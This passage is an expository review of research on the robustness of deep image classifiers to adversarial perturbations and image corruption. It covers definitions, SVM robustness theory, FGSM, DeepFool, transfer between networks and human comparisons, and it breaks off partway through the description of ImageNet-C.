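# Robustness of deep image classifiers to input perturbations: what experiments found and what theory could add

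## What it means for an image classifier to be robust

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list. From 2012 deep neural networks came to dominate the task, most of them convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A classifier is robust if small changes to a picture leave its label unchanged, and CNNs turned out to be surprisingly weak in this respect. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) shows a photograph that a leading network labels "whale", but labels "turtle" after a change that a viewer can barely detect. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013. Researchers have run experiments on it ever since and have also proved theorems about it since 2015, using the same few definitions in both kinds of work.

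### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The length of the list is the input dimension, d, and each image is a point in a space with d axes. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so d is 3,072. Networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so d is 150,528.

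A CNN first applies filters, which are small grids of weights, say three pixels by three. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products, then repeats this with the same weights at each of the other patches. A row of weights −1, 0, 1 gives 0.7 over brightness values 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0 over a uniform patch, so such a filter picks out edges. The network then applies a nonlinear step, which often just replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear step, a stack of filters would amount to one linear function. Pooling then shrinks the resulting grid of numbers, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block.

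After several rounds of this, the last layer combines the remaining numbers into one score per class. The softmax function usually rescales these scores to be positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for truck become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower a loss function, which measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels of the training images.

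Write $f_k(x)$ for the score of class k at image x. The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of points where the two scores tie:

$$\mathcal{B}_{i,j} = \{x : f_i(x) - f_j(x) = 0\}.$$

Together, the boundaries divide the space of images into regions, and all images in a region get the same label. For a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the input values, the boundary between two classes is flat. For a CNN, the boundary is a surface in 150,528 dimensions and cannot be drawn. Much of the research on robustness is in effect an attempt to find its shape.

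### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation r is a list of d changes, one for each input value, and the perturbed image is x + r. Whether r counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change in absolute value. For an image with four values and r = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0), the l2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and the l-infinity norm is 0.04.

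With so few values the two norms hardly differ, but in high dimension they can differ greatly. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing each of the 150,528 values of an ImageNet input by 0.01 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.01 but an l2 norm of about 3.9. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, makes both norms 1. The first change is therefore nearly four times as large as the second in the l2 norm, but a hundredth as large in the l-infinity norm. A robustness figure means very little without its norm, and early studies did not agree on one. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) tabulated the choices in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*: l2 for Szegedy and colleagues, l-infinity for Goodfellow and colleagues a year later, and the number of altered values for others.

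Wang and colleagues also objected to pixel norms in general. A person deciding whether a handwritten digit is a zero ignores the background pixels, so they argued that distance should reflect the features the person uses. They divided both the network and the human judge into a stage that extracts features and a simple decision based on those features, and measured perturbations in the human's feature space. The objection is fair, but nobody has a formula for that space for photographs. Norms are easy to compute, and most later theorems and experiments use them.

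### Risk and robustness

The usual measure of a classifier is its risk, the probability of error on an image drawn from the data distribution μ:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(f(x) \neq y(x)\big),$$

where f(x) is the label that the classifier assigns and y(x) is the correct one. Researchers estimate risk from a test set: 50 errors on 1,000 fresh images suggest a risk of about 5%.

Pointwise robustness is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label at a given image:

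$$\Delta(x; f) = \min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) \neq f(x).$$

Geometrically this is the distance from x to the decision boundary. (By convention, a perturbation that lands exactly on the boundary counts as changing the label.) For a linear classifier the distance takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose that inputs have two values and the label depends on the sign of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. At the point (2, 1) the expression equals 5. Divide by the l2 length of the weights (3, 4), which is also 5, and the distance is 1. The shortest route to the boundary is r = (−0.6, −0.8). In the l-infinity norm one divides by 3 + 4 instead, and the answer is about 0.71. The average of Δ(x; f) over the data distribution is the robustness of the classifier as a whole, which Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, write as

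$$\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\,\Delta(x; f).$$

The correct label y appears in the formula for risk but not in the formulas for robustness. Robustness concerns the nearest point x + r at which the classifier's label changes, even if the data distribution could never produce that point. Risk, by contrast, concerns typical images. Szegedy and colleagues had used a slightly different average, over the smallest perturbations that cause an error. An image that the classifier already gets wrong needs no perturbation under that definition, so their average cannot be higher than the robustness defined here.

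Perfect robustness is easy to achieve if accuracy does not matter. Let f be a constant classifier that returns "whale" for every input. No perturbation changes its label, so its robustness is infinite in any norm, but its risk is 99.9% on a test set with 1,000 equally common classes. Any useful claim about robustness therefore has to come with a claim about risk.

A classifier can also be accurate without being robust. Fawzi and colleagues constructed a task in which images of one class contain a vertical line and images of the other a horizontal line. They then brightened every pixel of the first class by a tiny amount and darkened every pixel of the second by the same amount. A linear classifier that sums all the pixels labels every image correctly, so its risk is zero. But it has learned nothing about the lines, and a uniform change in brightness too faint to see reverses its label. Test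 error alone cannot distinguish this classifier from one that has learned the direction of the line.

### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

A few images far from the boundary can raise the average distance even when many others are close to it. Experimenters therefore often fix a norm and a maximum perturbation size ε, and report robust accuracy, the share of test images for which f(x + r) is the correct label for every r of size at most ε. An image counts toward this share if the classifier labels it correctly and its pointwise robustness exceeds ε.

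It is impossible to test every perturbation r, so an attack, meaning an algorithm that searches for a damaging perturbation, can show that a classifier is not robust on an image but cannot show that it is. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds a damaging perturbation within the budget for 500 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 40%, and it may be much lower, since a better attack might succeed on some of the other 400. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. It is the share of test images for which a calculation guarantees the correct label under every allowed perturbation, either with certainty or at a stated confidence such as 99.9%. If the calculation succeeds for 250 of the 400 images on which the attack failed, certified accuracy is 25% and the other 150 remain undecided. True robust accuracy then lies between 25%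 and 40%, leaving aside the small chance of error in a statistical guarantee.

Plotting accuracy against attack strength is a practice from computer security. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, illustrate it with two hypothetical classifiers. The one that is more accurate on clean data becomes the less accurate of the two as the perturbation grows. They also say that attacks with full knowledge of the classifier give empirical upper bounds on how far its performance can degrade. These attacks bound what a less informed attacker could achieve with the same search, but if the search is poor, the real degradation can exceed what the experiment recorded. Fawzi and colleagues conclude in their 2017 review that applications that must withstand every attack need formal certificates, because testing against all possible attacks is practically impossible.

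### What researchers knew between 2013 and 2017

Fawzi (2016) began *Robust image classification*, a doctoral thesis at EPFL, by describing a decade of record performances on difficult datasets, then observed that "little is known" about how the same classifiers behave under random noise, geometric changes, occlusion or changes in lighting. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) called robustness an often overlooked property that is as important as accuracy.

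Wang and colleagues complained that existing studies were "mostly empirical" and offered little understanding of why the attacks work. They listed several unanswered questions, including what would make a classifier robust to every such attack, which parts of a network matter most, and how robustness relates to accuracy on new images. They were about to present their own theory, so they had reason to find existing theory lacking. Some theory did exist, since the 2015 analysis by Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard contained theorems. But those theorems covered linear and quadratic classifiers, while the failures that had prompted the research occurred in deep networks.

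The 2017 review supports the complaint, even though it was written by researchers in the field who had theorems of their own to report. It lists as open questions whether deeper or wider networks are more robust, why a perturbation computed for one network so often fools another, and whether any points lie far from the decision boundary. The researchers knew of no method that provably and effectively withstood adversarial perturbations, the kind chosen to change the label, on large datasets.

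### The theory that came before

Robustness had a mathematical literature long before 2013, and its best results concerned the support vector machine (SVM). In its basic form, an SVM is a linear classifier for two classes, with weights w and offset b, trained to maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. When no flat boundary separates the classes, training minimises a sum of hinge losses, max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0) for input x and label y = ±1, plus a penalty on the size of w. Statisticians had long justified this penalty, known as regularisation, as a limit on the classifier's complexity.

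Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the penalty is also exactly a protection against perturbed data. Let an adversary shift the training points by δ₁, …, δₘ, with total size Σ‖δᵢ‖ at most c. A shift of size ‖δᵢ‖ changes w·xᵢ by at most ‖w‖\*‖δᵢ‖, where ‖w‖\* is the matching "dual" norm (for l2 it is l2 again). The hinge loss never rises faster than its argument, so the total loss grows by at most c‖w‖\*. The adversary can reach that limit: if the classes are not separable, at least one point lies on the wrong side, and spending the whole budget on that point adds exactly c‖w‖\*. Hence

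$$\max_{\sum\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_i \max\big(1 - y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b),\,0\big) \;=\; c\,\|w\|^* + \sum_i \max\big(1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i+b),\,0\big).$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary regularised SVM, so training against the worst disturbance is the same problem as training with a penalty. This is an instance of robust optimisation, which minimises the worst possible loss over a set of disturbances. Similar results existed for regression. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) includes the result that the solution to the Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty drives many coefficients to zero, also solves a robust optimisation problem.

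It is natural to hope that such results carry over to CNNs. The proof above shows where they stop. It needs the worst shift of a point to have a formula, and it has one only because w·x is linear in x. For a deep network with weights θ and loss J, the corresponding problem is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{r_i\in U} J(x_i+r_i,\,y_i,\,\theta),$$

where U is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum has no general formula, and the outer problem loses the convexity that lets a solver find the best SVM. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, in *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015), cited the regression and SVM results as background and then trained networks on an approximation, alternating one small step on the perturbations with one on the weights. Nothing in the SVM theorem guarantees where that procedure ends up.

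The budget c also covers the whole training set, whereas an attacker can use the full budget on each image. Many SVMs map their inputs to another set of features and measure the margin there, so a wide margin need not mean a large distance in pixels. Xu and colleagues also used their equivalence to prove that SVMs perform well on new data because they resist local disturbances. The proof does not show that accurate classifiers must be robust, so it is consistent with accurate but fragile networks but does not explain them. Xu and colleagues described robust optimisation as "constructive rather than analytical", meaning that it is a way to build a robust classifier rather than to measure the robustness of an existing one.

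Work on spam filters came closer to the later experiments. In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled an adversary who alters data so that a classifier lets it through. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the adversary knows the classifier perfectly, and gave efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear classifier to defeat it. Their adversary looks for the message that differs least from the original spam and still passes the filter. The size of that difference is the filter's pointwise robustness at the original message. Biggio and Roli concluded that research on deep networks was rediscovering well-known phenomena, and that dating the field from 2014 was a misconception.

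Fawzi and colleagues had drawn the line differently in 2015. They described the security literature, including Dalvi's paper, as concerned with attacks that manipulate the learning system, for example through malicious training points, whereas they studied a fixed classifier. Biggio and Roli more accurately class Dalvi's attack as one made at test time, because it changes the message and not the training data. The security literature described the phenomenon first, but it did not explain why it occurs in deep networks. The algorithms for reverse engineering a filter worked only if the filter was linear, and a spammer's freedom to add and misspell words has no obvious counterpart in an imperceptible change to 150,528 pixel values. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard wanted a limit on the robustness of every classifier in a given family, however it is trained, and neither literature provided one.

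## Experiments that search for the smallest label-changing perturbation

A limit on the robustness of every classifier in a family requires a proof, but one can learn how fragile a particular network is by finding a damaging perturbation and measuring its size. The first experiments on deep networks did this by treating the distance from an image to the decision boundary as an optimisation problem and searching for a solution numerically, one image at a time.

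### Searching with a penalty

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, picked a wrong label l for an image x and looked for the smallest perturbation that produced it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^d.$$

The condition on the right keeps every pixel value within its legal range. The condition on the label is the difficult one. The function f returns only a label, and an unchanged label gives no hint of how close it is to changing. So they moved the label into a penalty and minimised

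$$c\,\|r\| + J(x+r,\,l,\,\theta) \quad \text{with} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^d,$$

where J is the training loss, computed as if l were the correct label. J falls smoothly as the network's score for l rises, so a search can follow its gradient downhill. The weights θ stay fixed and only the pixels change. The gradient comes from backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies gradients during training, and a standard optimiser called L-BFGS takes the steps.

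The constant c sets the price of a large perturbation. If c is very high, the best r is close to zero and the label stays as it was. If c is very low, the search reaches label l but has little reason to keep r small. The smallest perturbation therefore comes from the largest c at which the search still succeeds, and Fawzi and colleagues describe it this way in their 2017 review. (Szegedy's paper has "minimum" at this point, which does not fit its own formula.)

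If J were convex, the procedure would find the smallest perturbation that produces label l. J is not convex for a deep network, so the search can return a larger perturbation than necessary. The perturbation can also be larger than necessary if another wrong label is closer to the image than l. Finding the smallest label-changing perturbation for one ImageNet image would therefore take 999 searches, one for each wrong label.

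### Distances, and a comparison with random noise

Szegedy and colleagues tried the search on AlexNet, the CNN that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, on a network with about a billion weights trained on YouTube images, and on several small networks for MNIST. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so d is 784. They reported that the search succeeded for every network and image they tried.

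For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The paper's MNIST experiments defined distortion as the root-mean-square change per value. If the AlexNet figure uses the same definition, it amounts to less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file, or an l2 norm of about 2.5. The paper's randomly chosen AlexNet examples were all labeled "ostrich" after perturbation, so the average may be the distance to one arbitrary class when other classes were nearer.

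The fullest figures concern six MNIST classifiers, none of them convolutional. Two were networks with two hidden layers and test errors of about 1.6%. Average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced their accuracy to zero. Three were linear classifiers, and the most accurate of these needed an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as the networks. Another, with a very strong penalty on its weights, needed 0.14, but it also misclassified 20% of the unperturbed test digits.

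Random noise caused far fewer errors than the chosen perturbations, so a test with random noise alone would have made these networks look robust. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the chosen perturbations, caused no errors in the two deeper networks. At 0.3, about five times the size of the chosen perturbations, it caused errors on 5.0% and 4.3% of the images. At 1, a person could hardly read the digits, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

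### Transfer between networks

Perturbations found for one network can also cause errors in others, so they do not depend solely on the accidents of that network's training. Szegedy and colleagues fed the images perturbed for each of six MNIST classifiers to the other five. Images made for the larger of the two deeper networks caused an error rate of 20.3% in the smaller, while those made for the smaller caused a rate of only 6.6% in the larger. Random noise of greater size had caused no errors.

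They then split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other. Perturbations found for one of the first two networks, with an average size of 0.062, caused 26.2% errors in the other network trained on the same digits. They caused 5.9% errors in the network trained on the other half, a modest increase over the 2.4% caused by random noise of similar size. When the same perturbations were stretched to a size of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% in the network trained on the same digits and 43% in the one trained on the other half, while random noise of that size caused less than 3%.

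A minimal perturbation computed for one network may point roughly toward another network's boundary but fall short of it, because it is only just large enough to cross the first network's boundary. Whether perturbations transfer between networks matters for security, because an attacker can compute them on their own network and use them against one they cannot inspect.

Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation. They suggested that the damaging inputs might be extremely improbable, and so absent from test sets, yet dense, "much like the rational numbers". Almost every image would then have one close to it.

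### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a much simpler explanation, which also gave them a much cheaper attack. They began with a linear score w·x, where w is the list of weights. A perturbation r changes the score by w·r. Suppose that no value may change by more than ε, so the l-infinity norm of r is at most ε. The largest increase comes from adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Each value then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and the total is

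$$w\cdot r = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

With weights 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4 and ε = 0.01, the contributions are 0.005, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.004, so the score moves by a negligible 0.012. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01 and ε stays at 0.01, the score moves by about 0.08 for an MNIST digit with 784 values and by about 15 for an ImageNet input with 150,528 values. No single value changes by more than 0.01 in either case. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel out.

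The label changes only if the shift exceeds the gap between the score and the boundary. This gap may also grow with d, for instance if the two classes differ in every pixel. The argument therefore assumes that the gap grows more slowly than the sum of the weights. Whether it does depends on the data and the training, but the measured fragility of linear classifiers suggests that the assumption often holds.

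Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers try to keep them close to it, because near-linear networks are easier to train. The common nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero is linear on either side of zero. If a network behaves almost linearly around an image, the gradient of the loss plays the part of the weights, and the best perturbation is approximately

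$$r = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y, \theta)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient calculation, without repeated search or a choice of target label. It is exact for a linear classifier with two classes.

Goodfellow and colleagues' attack caused high error rates in the networks they tried. A maxout network (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional version misclassified 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1. The error rate of a linear classifier separating threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change of 0.25 in every pixel is plainly visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this was acceptable because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank and people can still read the altered digits easily.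 On ImageNet, they illustrated the attack with a photograph that GoogLeNet, a leading CNN, mislabelled at ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

They also used near-linearity to explain transfer, in which a perturbation made for one network fools others. If a perturbation's direction matters more than the exact point it reaches, it will also cause errors in any network whose gradient points in a broadly similar direction. They suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. To test this, they perturbed digits to fool a maxout network, then gave them to a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear because its units respond only near a learned centre. The linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network on 84.6% of the digits that both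 got wrong. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. They conceded that linearity did not account for all the shared mistakes.

The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test digits. Among the deeper networks trained with units of this kind, every one that resisted perturbation also fitted its training data badly.

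### DeepFool

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, whether or not the pixel matters, and takes a single step of a preset size. It causes errors quickly but is a poor way to measure the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed *DeepFool* to measure this accurately, and quickly enough for ImageNet networks.

They started from the fact that the distance to a flat boundary has a formula. For a classifier whose label is the sign of f(x), DeepFool replaces f near the current point by its linear approximation, moves to the nearest point where that approximation is zero, and repeats from there. One step is

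$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i).$$

For inputs with two values and f(x) = x₁² − x₂, the boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁². The search starts at (1.5, 0.25), where f is 2. The gradient is (2x₁, −1), here (3, −1), and its squared length is 10. The first step is therefore −2/10 times (3, −1), or (−0.6, 0.2), which leads to (0.9, 0.45). Because the boundary is curved, this point is not quite on it, and f is still 0.36. The gradient there is (1.8, −1), and the second step leads to about (0.747, 0.535), where f is 0.023. A third step reduces f to about 0.0001. The three steps add up to a perturbation of length 0.818.

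In this example the points approach the boundary without ever crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw the same behaviour in practice, so they multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross the boundary. Doing the same here gives a perturbation of length 0.834. The true distance is 0.800, to the point (0.817, 0.668), so DeepFool overestimates it by about 4%. This happens because DeepFool takes the best step from each current point, which does not guarantee that the sum of the steps is the best perturbation from the start. The shortest perturbation always meets the boundary at a right angle, but the one DeepFool finds here does not.

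With more than two classes, the algorithm calculates this distance for every other class, replacing f with the difference between that class's score and the current class's score, and then steps toward the nearest class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. It usually needed fewer than three steps to change a label.

They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image and averaged over the test images. For the fast gradient sign method, they used the smallest ε that caused errors on 90% of the images. The table gives their results in the l2 norm.

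| Network | Images | Test error | DeepFool | L-BFGS search | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 1% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | not run | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | not run | 0.047 |

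For the Network in Network classifier, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and the L-BFGS search took more than 50. DeepFool's perturbations were much smaller in the l2 norm than those of the fast gradient sign method, partly because that method was designed for the l-infinity norm. DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller in the l-infinity norm, by a factor of about two to three on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

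The ImageNet results attracted the most attention, but people have quoted them inconsistently. In their 2017 review, Fawzi and colleagues put the average perturbation at 100 times smaller than the typical norm of an image. The text of the original article gives 1,000 times, but its measurements work out to about 370 times for CaffeNet and 530 times for GoogLeNet. The review's figure, which amounts to a change of one per cent of the image's norm, is therefore cautious.

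The rows of the same table differ in number of classes, type of picture and architecture as well as input dimension, so they cannot show that networks become more fragile as images get larger.

### An upper bound at one image

If a search returns a perturbation r that changes the label of x, the pointwise robustness Δ(x; f) is at most ‖r‖. Running the network once on x + r confirms this, however the search found r. Later work can only lower this bound. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, the L-BFGS search gave 0.039, and DeepFool reduced it to 0.030. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) then introduced attacks for three norms that improved on earlier attacks.

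Searches of this kind can't give a lower bound on the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation, because they can miss a smaller one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets the fast gradient sign method left some images correctly classified however large they made ε. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network further on perturbed images, the same method overestimated the gain in robustness and missed an initial drop in robustness that DeepFool detected. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier taken a step toward a lower bound by calculating a limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input.

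An average over test images likewise estimates only an upper bound on that network's robustness on that kind of image, and it cannot be generalized to untested networks.

### Isolated points or regions

A successful search finds one misclassified input but does not show how the classifier labels the inputs around it. If misclassified inputs were scattered points, as the comparison with the rational numbers suggested, they would matter little in practice, because even a tiny further change would restore the correct label.

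A standard network's adversarial examples cannot be isolated points, because its scores are continuous functions of the pixels. If a wrong class has strictly the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score throughout some small ball around that point, though the ball could be tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image of a four along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and plotted the ten class scores. The scores rose and fell almost linearly with the perturbation size ε, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

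Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, used an L-BFGS search to make 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear classifier and a CNN for MNIST, and OverFeat, a CNN for ImageNet. They then perturbed each adversarial image and its original in random directions by adding Gaussian noise, 100 times at each noise level, and recorded the resulting labels. The noise variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial distortion.

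The noise had to be considerably stronger than the distortion that had produced the adversarial images to drive all of them out of their wrong labels, especially for OverFeat. For nearly every OverFeat image, either all 100 noisy copies kept the label or all 100 lost it. The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones. Tabacof and Valle concluded that many adversarial images, though not necessarily all, lie in relatively dense regions. They offered this as a reason for transfer, since a slightly different boundary would still leave much of such a region on the wrong side.

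The experiment rules out scattered points, but it is less informative about how thick the regions are. Random noise spreads its length over all d directions, so its component toward the boundary is typically only about 1/√d of its length. OverFeat's input has 146,523 values, which makes that fraction about 1/383. If an adversarial image lies past a flat boundary by 1% of the distortion's length, noise as long as the distortion would still rarely move it back across. A region can therefore pass this test easily even if it is very thin in the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

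### Too complex or too linear

By the end of 2015, researchers had proposed two opposed explanations for adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed to the complexity of deep networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues to the networks' excessive linearity. Both groups had relied on successful attacks, which are compatible with either explanation. The fast gradient sign method, for example, would work on an exactly linear function, but also on a strongly curved one whose gradient points in roughly the right direction.

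Some of the evidence counts against the simplest version of the linear account. If linearity alone explained fragility, a linear classifier should be the most fragile. On MNIST, Tabacof and Valle found their linear classifier no more susceptible than their CNN, and the linear and deeper classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues had needed almost the same distortion. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the account more directly. A network whose only nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero is made up of many linear pieces, and one can calculate exactly where a straight line crosses from one piece to the next. On the linear account, an image and its perturbed version should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the direction chosen by the fast gradient sign method crossed significantly more pieces than a random direction did.

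The 2019 paper treats this result as a refutation, but it refutes only the strict assumption that the network is exactly linear between the two images. The network could still be nearly linear, because a function can cross many pieces whose slopes barely differ and remain almost straight. The lines that Goodfellow and colleagues plotted were piecewise linear too. *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019) presents a stronger challenge to their account. Moosavi Dezfooli trained networks to have lower curvature, which made them more nearly linear around the images, and their robustness increased. He altered the supposed cause and observed the effect, which cannot be done by searching for perturbations on a finished network.

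### Networks of 2025 and 2026

AlexNet, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet are now outdated, and so are the distances measured on them, but newer classifiers appear to have the same weakness. Many of these are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another instead of sliding filters across it. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent studies show these models remain vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, much as CNNs are.

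Training on image captions does not seem to fix the problem either. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) covers CLIP, a family of models that classify a picture by matching it with short texts. On a range of image datasets, versions with encoders trained for robustness kept much more of their accuracy under attack than the original models, but were somewhat less accurate on clean images. A network without special training probably still fails in the way Szegedy and colleagues described, though these two papers do not show whether its distance to the boundary is larger or smaller than AlexNet's was.

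## Experiments with random noise, image damage and geometric change

An attack changes pixels to fool a particular network. Photographs also change for ordinary reasons, such as poor focus, low light, heavy compression or a tilted camera. Image damage that isn't aimed at the classifier is called corruption. To test its effect, researchers damage a set of test images by a fixed procedure and count the errors, without having to search for the worst perturbation.

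### Blur, noise and compression

In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) damaged copies of 10,000 ImageNet test images, ten from each class, in five ways at increasing strengths: Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, reduced contrast, JPEG compression and JPEG2000 compression. They then tested four trained CNNs on these copies, including a version of AlexNet, the similar VGG-CNN-S, and two deeper networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

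Even moderate blur significantly reduced the accuracy of all four networks. Blur with a standard deviation of two pixels changed the label of one image from Persian cat, which was correct, to toy poodle. Noise had a similar effect, though accuracy fell more slowly for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet than for the two shallower networks. At a noise standard deviation of 90, on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, average accuracy was below 20%.

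Compression and reduced contrast did much less harm. Accuracy began to fall only below a JPEG quality of about 10 out of 100. This agrees with *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*, in which Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues (2020) later found a significant penalty at high compression on a range of tasks.

Dodge and Karam also compared the outputs of VGG-16's filters for the cat photograph before and after damage. Blur hardly changed the first layer's outputs but considerably changed those of the last convolutional layer. Noise already triggered many filters in the first layer. Dodge and Karam suggested that networks may depend on fine textures, which blur removes, but one photograph isn't enough to test this idea.

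### Networks and human observers

Dodge and Karam wrote that people could still easily recognise the noisiest images, but they did not test any people. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested people in a laboratory for *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*. Observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise that limits further processing in the brain. The networks pass an image through their layers only once, so a longer look would have given people an unfair advantage. Observers then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle.

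The table gives accuracy on images without noise and on images in which each pixel value changed by a random amount of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | No noise | Noise of up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

VGG-16 was more accurate than people on the clean images but far less accurate on the noisy ones. The experiment had only five observers, including one of the paper's authors, but these limitations can't explain a gap of 31 percentage points. Removing colour had a much smaller effect, lowering the networks' accuracy by 4.8 points on average and people's by 1.9.

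At noise levels of 0.6 and above, AlexNet and GoogLeNet also made a different kind of mistake, labelling practically every image "bottle". They were not simply defaulting to the most common category in their training data.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of image change and 82,880 human trials, with ResNet-152 and VGG-19 as the newer networks. People and networks did about equally well on the two colour changes, but people did better on the other ten, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation.

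### Training on damaged images

If networks fail on noise because they have never seen any, training on noisy images should help. In the same 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50-style networks from scratch on damaged images from the 16 categories. A network trained on one kind of damage far outperformed human observers on that kind, so the architecture can cope with noise.

The improvement rarely extended to other damage. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other (chance is 6.25% with 16 categories). Training on more kinds of image helped little. Two networks were each trained on eight kinds, with one of the two noises left out, and their accuracy on the missing noise was only 11 to 14%, compared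 with above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

The training set was about a fifth the size of ImageNet, so a larger one might have given better results. But a 2016 study by Vasiljevic and colleagues had similarly found that training a network further on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types.

### ImageNet-C

A benchmark for corruption therefore has to include many kinds of damage, and the networks should not have trained on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C on these principles. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images:

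- noise: Gaussian, shot (from the random arrival of light) and impulse (a colour version of salt-and-pepper)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
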